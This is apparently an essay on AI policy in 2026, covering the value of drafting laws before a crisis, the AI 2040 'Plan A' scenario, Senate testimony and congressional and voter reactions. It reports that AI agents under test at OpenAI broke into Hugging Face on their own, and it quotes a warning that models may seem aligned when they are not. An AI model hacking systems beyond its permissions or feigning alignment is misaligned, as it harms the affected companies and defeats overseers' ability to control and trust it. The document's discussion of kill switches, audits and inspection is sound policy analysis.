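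Another proposal would let companies use a model internally only if it had finished training at least six months before. If each model helps build the next, and building one takes four months, this wait would lengthen the cycle from four months to ten. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei floated a wait of 60 to 90 days in a legislative outline. That would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months. It would be much better to debate the difference before an attack than in the week after one.

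His argument is weakest where it assumes that a shock would create support for the policy that had been prepared. After a serious disaster, politicians attend first to the damage. In March 2020 Congress approved about $2 trillion in response to the pandemic, nearly all of it for relief and treatment rather than for preventing the next one. A cyberattack on the power grid might likewise lead Congress to fund the grid. Supporters of a draft law on training AI models would still have to convince Congress that the law addressed the cause of the attack.

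### What is a plan worth?

A rough formula helps to show when drafting is worth the trouble:

value = chance of a window × chance of use × gain over an improvised plan − cost.

Suppose a team spends $2 million on drafting an AI law and discussing it with officials. Each year there is a 20% chance that the first suitable window opens, if it hasn't already, so the chance within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it opens, there is a 5% chance that Congress uses the draft. Using it does $1 billion more good than the law Congress would have written without it. All these numbers are invented. In millions of dollars, the plan is worth

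0.672 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 2 ≈ 31.6.

The gain from a plan written in advance is measured against an improvised plan, because Congress would probably pass something anyway. The gain is close to zero for a clause that a lawyer could write in an afternoon. The result also depends heavily on the chance that the plan is used. If that chance were one in a thousand, the plan would lose about $1.3 million.

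Plans also get out of date. If the draft loses 30% of its usefulness each year, a window in the second year is worth only 70% as much, and one in the third year 49%. Each later year also counts for less because the window may already have opened, so the 0.672 in the formula becomes

0.2 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴) ≈ 0.43,

where 0.56 is 0.8 × 0.7.

| Usefulness lost each year | Value of the plan ($ million) |
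|---|---|
| None | 31.6 |
| 30% | 19.5 |
| 60% | 12.7 |

If the team could keep the draft current for $500,000 a year, it would pay for at most four revisions, or $2 million in total. In the 30% case, these revisions would raise the plan's value from $19.5 million to at least $29.6 million. Funders who pay for a draft should therefore usually pay for its upkeep too. However, updating the text would not have been enough to get the pandemic playbook used once the people who wrote it had left.

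### What forecasts can add

Forecasts can help a team choose which crises to plan for. Suppose a team can prepare only one plan. It puts the chance of a major AI cyberattack at 20% and the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 5%, but thinks a plan for the pandemic would do three times as much good. Multiplying each chance by the plan's relative benefit gives 0.20 for the cyberattack plan and 0.15 for the pandemic plan, so the cyberattack plan is better. If a forecast about what AI can do in biology raised the team's estimate for the pandemic to 8%, the pandemic plan would be better, at 0.24. A forecast that changed both estimates by the same proportion would not change the choice.

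Forecasts of capabilities can also help drafters keep a plan from becoming outdated. A draft that regulates only models trained with computation above a fixed limit will miss dangerous ones if developers learn to train them with less. If forecasters expect fast progress in algorithms, the drafters can let an agency lower the limit each year, though the agency would need enough staff to do it. CAISI, the US government's main AI agency, runs on about $15 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

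Forecasts are most clearly useful for anything that takes a long time to build. Tom Milton runs a British laboratory that makes tools for checking how AI chips are used. He estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on this problem. If the United States and China agreed next month to pause the training of advanced models, he thinks they could verify it only by shutting data centres down completely. With better tools, the centres could keep running existing models for customers while inspectors confirmed that nobody was training new ones. Funders can use a forecast of when a deal might be needed to decide how soon to start, as in the earlier example of a pause in 2029.

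Forecasts are much less useful for predicting the day a policy window opens, because that depends on which accident happens, who is president and what else is in the news. Most of a plan's contents don't depend on the date. Whether an AI law passes in 2027 or 2032, its drafters have to decide who can order a company to stop training, how the company can appeal and where the money comes from. Similarly, officials in the Crimson Contagion exercise didn't need a better flu forecast to settle who was in charge.

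So the commenter was right that much of the planning can go ahead without more forecasting. A team with no draft could learn much more from a few weeks with someone who knows which disasters are becoming more likely than from another year's work on its median date for AGI.

### Bad laws can be ready too

A crisis can help bad proposals pass as easily as good ones, and critics of the PATRIOT Act think this happened in 2001. Opponents of secret searches had earlier defeated a proposal to allow them for drug crimes, but they lost within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when the stated purpose was fighting terrorism. Agents later used the power mostly in drug cases. The National Security Agency relied on another section of the Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised this.

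Congress also dropped some safeguards from earlier proposals. In 2000 a House committee approved a bill that would have required agents to show a judge specific facts before recording whom a suspect contacted. The 2001 law extended the power to the internet without that requirement.

This possibility belongs in the formula. If a prepared law is $1 billion better than an improvised one 80% of the time and $3 billion worse 20% of the time, its average gain is

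0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.2 billion,

a fifth of the earlier figure. If the chance that it's worse rises to 25%, the gain vanishes and the team has wasted its $2 million. A few weeks spent looking for ways the draft could go wrong may therefore be worth more than improving its chance of passing.

Refusing to write drafts wouldn't solve the problem, because interested parties would still write them. In the autumn of 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that someone had leaked a bill Anthropic had been taking around Congress, which he considered weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. 80,000 Hours thought Anthropic's bill would make it harder to stop dangerous training. A company may sincerely believe its bill is good for the public, but it can afford to have one ready at all times. If political will suddenly shifts and only the companies have a finished bill, Congress may well start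 from theirs.

Expiry dates are the usual protection against hasty laws, but they protect less than they seem to. Congress set 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An AI law might work better if it expired unless an independent review found that it had worked, with the reviewers and their questions named in the original text. Its drafters could also publish the text well before any crisis and ask AI companies and civil liberties groups to criticize it. That would give the proposal the years of criticism that Kingdon thought it would need. Staffers negotiating late at night would also at least know which safeguards they were being asked to remove.

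## What moved politicians during the AI alarm of 2026?

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about how governments could delay superintelligence. Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face. By early December American politicians were talking about AI far more than they had in the spring. But Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law on the safety of the most advanced models, and no bill or agreement appears to be copied from Plan A.

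### Five months of alarm

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The AI Futures Project publishes Plan A |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,300 AI company employees ask the government to prepare to slow AI research |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, calls for a slowdown |
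| 14 September | President Trump calls the danger a hoax |
| 29 September | Trump and six company heads sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

The order of events helps separate the possible causes. Sanger and Volz reported in mid-September, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, that until the week before, many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. So the break-in had little visible effect on Congress for about eight weeks, though members spend most of August away from Washington.

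Coxon's resignation had a much faster effect. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on social media that the two companies professed deep concern while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". According to Sanger and Volz, this prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations. Kokotajlo's public split with OpenAI in 2024 had no similar effect. AI was weaker then, and no AI had yet broken into a company on its own, so a warning like Coxon's would have been easier to dismiss.

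The Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* also credits Coxon with prompting Amodei's essay. Coxon may have affected its timing, but Amodei had raised similar concerns before. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed Amodei.

Trump signed the accord 15 days after writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but he could have done so without changing his mind, even if he thought the danger was a hoax. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Early in the summer, Trump had already signed an executive order that let companies submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review.

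### What Plan A recommends

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and four co-authors, tells a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, companies would have built it in 2030. AI Futures Project called the story a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it simply assumes the government follows the authors' advice.

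ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, sets out the stages of the plan. In 2029 the United States and China stop developing new models but keep using the ones they have. Most other countries join by 2030. Until 2035 companies may improve AI only up to the level of top human experts. The limit stays there for the next four years while researchers learn how to train reliably honest AIs. Superintelligence arrives from 2040 onward.

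Plan A would send all new AI chips to data centres with foreign inspectors, so that America and China could check on each other. Centres that only answer customers' questions would stay private, but those that train new models would have to publish their work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that auditors in the chip factories would also track new chips, so that America could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's were in places it could inspect. The publication rule also serves the plan's second aim, to stop one company or country from controlling all the best AI. If everyone can read the leaders' methods, dozens of companies can catch up.

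The deal could make things worse if it collapsed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as many chips would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as many would make it about ten times as fast. Suppose a company would need a year to get from fully automated research to superintelligence with the chips it had when the deal began. If the world built a hundred times as many chips before the deal collapsed, that might take only five weeks. The authors therefore want new data centres to have kill switches that either country can use. For anyone who doubts the switches would work, they suggest building America's new centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

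### An audience that might not listen

The authors didn't expect quick success. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". He seems to have been thinking of a later crisis. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report of his interview with the *Washington Post*, he expects an American president to panic about AI one day and hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. Friedman and Kingdon described the same strategy.

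A Semafor columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, and wondered whether a more optimistic pitch would work better. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He hoped more savvy people would turn it into something compelling.

Others doubted that politicians would read the scenario at all. In a discussion that Tremlett (2026) started on the Effective Altruism Forum with *AI 2040*, one reader complained that politicians neither know nor care about the scenario's obscure decision theory. Tremlett guessed that politicians' staffers read such work, and that it gives the authors enough status to be asked for advice. Tremlett suggested, for example, that Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*.

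If that guess is right, the document led to the meeting, which the LessWrong commenter who wanted fewer documents and more meetings overlooked. Sanders is also the politician the forecasters most likely influenced. He met Kokotajlo before July, and in September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Plan A aims for superintelligence to be built eventually, and many other people had been calling for a ban. A note from Sanders' staff about what they took from the interview would be better evidence of that influence than any comparison of the texts.

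A reader on the authors' blog made a more serious objection, arguing that Plan A works only if both presidential candidates in 2028 come to see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't handle without China. The reader said that most politicians see AI and China as two separate problems, and that a government that frightened might simply take over the AI companies. The reader thought a takeover would be politically attractive, but Plan A doesn't cover that possibility.

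Kokotajlo changed his estimates soon after the plan was published. It has five options, from racing as fast as possible (Plan D) to shutting AI development down (Plan S). After the Hugging Face break-in, he raised the chance of Plan A, his own proposal, from 15% to 18% and cut the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to figures the host read out on a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August. So he thought the incident had made doing nothing much less likely, but only three of the ten percentage points went to Plan A. The other seven presumably went to shutting AI down or to milder measures, such as slowing by a few months while staying ahead of China. Governments may also adopt something like Plan A because events force them to, without anybody having read it.

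He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until America and China reach a deal. He now thought that serious domestic rules would probably come first and make a deal easier, and his advice to the Senate eight weeks later was entirely domestic. Here events changed the forecasters' plan, and the evidence for that is better than the evidence that the plan had any effect on events.

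### What the senators heard

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee that invited Kokotajlo to give a five-minute talk, later published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo is a professional forecaster, but he gave only one probability, a roughly 50% chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He didn't mention Plan A or a deal with China. He relied mostly on the Hugging Face break-in, which he returned to several times, and on Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher he quoted twice, who had warned that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they aren't.

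He asked for far more openness about what happens inside AI companies. He complained that METR, a group that tests AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research, citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development and suggesting 10% as an example of a lower share.

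His own rule of thumb gives a rough idea of what that would do. If ten times as much computing power makes research three times as fast, then a fivefold cut slows it by a factor of

3^(log₁₀ 5) ≈ 2.2,

so a year's progress would take a little over two years. The companies would still have the chips, and could use them to serve customers or study safety.

The testimony can't explain Hawley's interest in AI. Two weeks before the hearing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Hawley already had a safety bill. The testimony could still affect what he does next.

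### Two other plans on the table

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote its proposals in response to the employees' letter. The employees wanted the government to be able to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, their case rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Its researchers found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but weren't sure how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

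In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if automated research turned out to be harmless. They also ruled out anything that would put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody was likely to misuse. Their recommendations range from rules on reporting incidents to technology for checking international agreements. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI, the government's main AI agency, at least $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2045 could agree on most of these measures, so an official wouldn't have to choose a forecast first.

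If slowing down became necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government set a danger threshold and give companies that crossed it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Kokotajlo asked senators for much the same shift, but he wanted it immediately.

The other plan is about who in Congress should write the rules. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a temporary committee with members from both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research. AI affects jobs, the military and much else, so no existing committee is the obvious one to lead. A special committee could gather expertise, but it would also take power from the leaders of existing committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that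 some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel.

### Looking for copied ideas

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes more than a dozen AI bills and outlines. The table compares the proposals with those texts and the accord to show whether anyone copied an unusual detail.

| Proposal | Closest official text | Evidence of copying |
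|---|---|---|
| A verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | None in the survey's list of safety bills | None |
| Publish all research on new models (Plan A) | The FRONTIER Act would make companies publish a safety framework and send the government confidential risk reports | Very weak, since the bill is much narrower and may be older |
| Kill switches that America and China can both use (Plan A) | The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies able to shut down their own systems | Very weak, since only the name is similar |
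| Outside inspectors (Plan A) | The accord and the FRONTIER Act both include outside auditors | Very weak, since audits are a common idea |
| Cut research to about 10% of computing power (Kokotajlo's testimony) | None | None |
| Incident reporting rules (Institute for Progress) | The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours | None, since the bill came first |
| $84 million a year for CAISI (Institute for Progress) | None | None |
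| A joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee | Weak, since others had similar ideas |

A 10% limit on research computing or an $84 million budget for CAISI would be good evidence of influence if either appeared in a later bill, because few people would choose those figures independently. "Kill switch" is weak evidence because so many people use the phrase. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced his own kill switch bill in September, and a switch that lets a company stop its own model has little in common with one that lets China disable an American data centre.

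Crowell & Moring say that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, but Fist and colleagues say July. If June is right, the bill came before Plan A, the break-in and the letter, so none of them can have inspired its original text. The Institute's researchers cite it as an existing bill, so in this case Congress influenced the think tank.

The Center for American Progress' article appears to date from November. Democrats had proposed a select committee in September, so the Center probably added support to an idea already in circulation. The article's title is more interesting, because in it a mainstream Democratic think tank called automated AI research a danger that Congress should deal with quickly. Automated AI research also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, which came out 19 months earlier.

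The same idea appears in several political proposals. Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design more capable AIs. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until the government has safeguards in place. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked with Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting the act to require disclosure and audits of such research. The Sanders bill includes the ability to speed up AI research among the marks of superintelligence.

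The strongest evidence that forecasts affected the debate is a provision in the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, but even this evidence is weak. The provision would require companies to report certain internal models that could substantially automate AI research. Plan A and the employees' letter came too late to explain it. *AI 2027* came early enough, but so did *Situational Awareness* and the AI companies' own statements that they were trying to automate their research. Kokotajlo himself says that AI researchers have discussed automating AI research since the field began. His team may well have helped make the idea familiar in Washington, which would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense, but nobody can tell from the bills whether it did.

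### The reasons politicians gave

Politicians who wanted action mostly pointed to the Hugging Face hack or to warnings from AI insiders. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the hack a real warning sign and has proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act that would set standards for using AI agents securely. Hillary Clinton said AI leaders were basically asking the government to stop them before something really bad happened. Sanders told the Senate in December that it was insane to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we can't control. Barack Obama worried that AI was moving very fast in private hands.

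Nobody mentioned a scenario or a date for AGI in these statements. Forecasts may still have influenced the speakers, since people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable and a hack is easier to explain to voters than a probability distribution. But if long forecasts had been a major cause, someone would probably have mentioned one in a month when almost everyone in Washington was asked about AI.

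Some of the insiders' warnings were forecasts, however. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The employees' letter depends on a forecast that companies will soon automate their research. These predictions were short, came from people who could see unreleased models, and extended something that had just happened. A 70-page scenario by outsiders has none of these advantages, though the insiders may have read it. It would help to know how many of the 1,300 employees had read *AI 2027* and whether it affected their decision to sign, and surveying them would be much easier than surveying senators.

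Politicians who opposed a slowdown usually talked about China. Trump said, when asked on 10 September, that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said America couldn't have a moratorium because China would overtake it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different reason. He suspected that the companies wanted to slow down partly because they could be sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and he told them they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

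Kokotajlo's team may have made the argument about China a little stronger, though Trump and Johnson would almost certainly have raised China anyway. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that the researcher Richard Ngo had criticized the team's scenarios for reinforcing the idea of a race even while arguing for a way out of it. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right. He said the team had written about the race because policymakers in Washington already thought that way.

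The size of the risk didn't determine how politicians responded either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of mass extinction within a decade above 10%. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney had argued that the government must act even on a 1% chance that terrorists would get help with a nuclear weapon. Trump's government heard a figure at least ten times as high and asked companies to regulate themselves. The Bush administration already wanted to act, and Cheney trusted the people who warned him, whereas Trump called the warnings about AI a conspiracy.

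Former officials told Sanger and Volz that people in the White House and elsewhere wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid to cross President Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, said that technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, which were then changed or dropped. The officials who wanted to do more already believed in the danger and considered it a priority, so briefing them again wouldn't have produced a policy.

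### What voters cared about

Politicians may have been anticipating the November election during the alarm in September. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in key races, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

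In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, while Gallup found that only 1% of Americans considered computers and technology the country's most important problem. The gap is probably due mainly to how the questions were asked. Gallup's respondents had to choose among problems, whereas voters in the exit poll were asked about one issue after another and could call all of them major. Nearly 90% called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026).

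Surveys that ranked the issues put AI well down the list. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* lists the top three as the economy, health care and the war with Iran. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* likewise attributes the result to prices, the war and corruption. The 56% also combines two subjects. A voter who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill would give the same answer as one who fears human extinction, even though they want different laws.

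Still, the public does seem uneasy about AI itself. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast. A politician who already wanted to regulate AI could take that as permission, but the poll gives her little reason to prefer Plan A to the FRONTIER Act, or either of them to a ban.

### Where officials took binding action

Alarm in Washington produced a lot of activity in Congress. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders include Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research at the June 2025 hearing. But Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported on 16 September that the window for acting before the election was "essentially shut", a week or so after Coxon had opened it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*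 (2026) attributed the inaction to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. In December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI.

Binding decisions came faster on other subjects. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of them were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to ordinary zoning rules. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that includes protection for electricity customers from data centres' costs. People can support these measures without a forecast of superintelligence, because they address a harm that is visible on a bill or from a window.

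The federal government also tightened its rules on AI chips, after a scandal unrelated to rogue AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist.

When the scandal broke, members of Congress revised the text of several existing chip bills and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. By the start of December both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. This is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy window. The scandal fitted politicians' existing worry about China, whereas anyone proposing to slow American AI had to argue against that worry.

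New safety laws are harder to pass because Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. If every member votes, united Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, a quarter of the Republican senators, to override him. The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead with her stronger version without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. If she does, the bill would be stricter on AI companies but might lose some of the Republican votes needed to override a veto.
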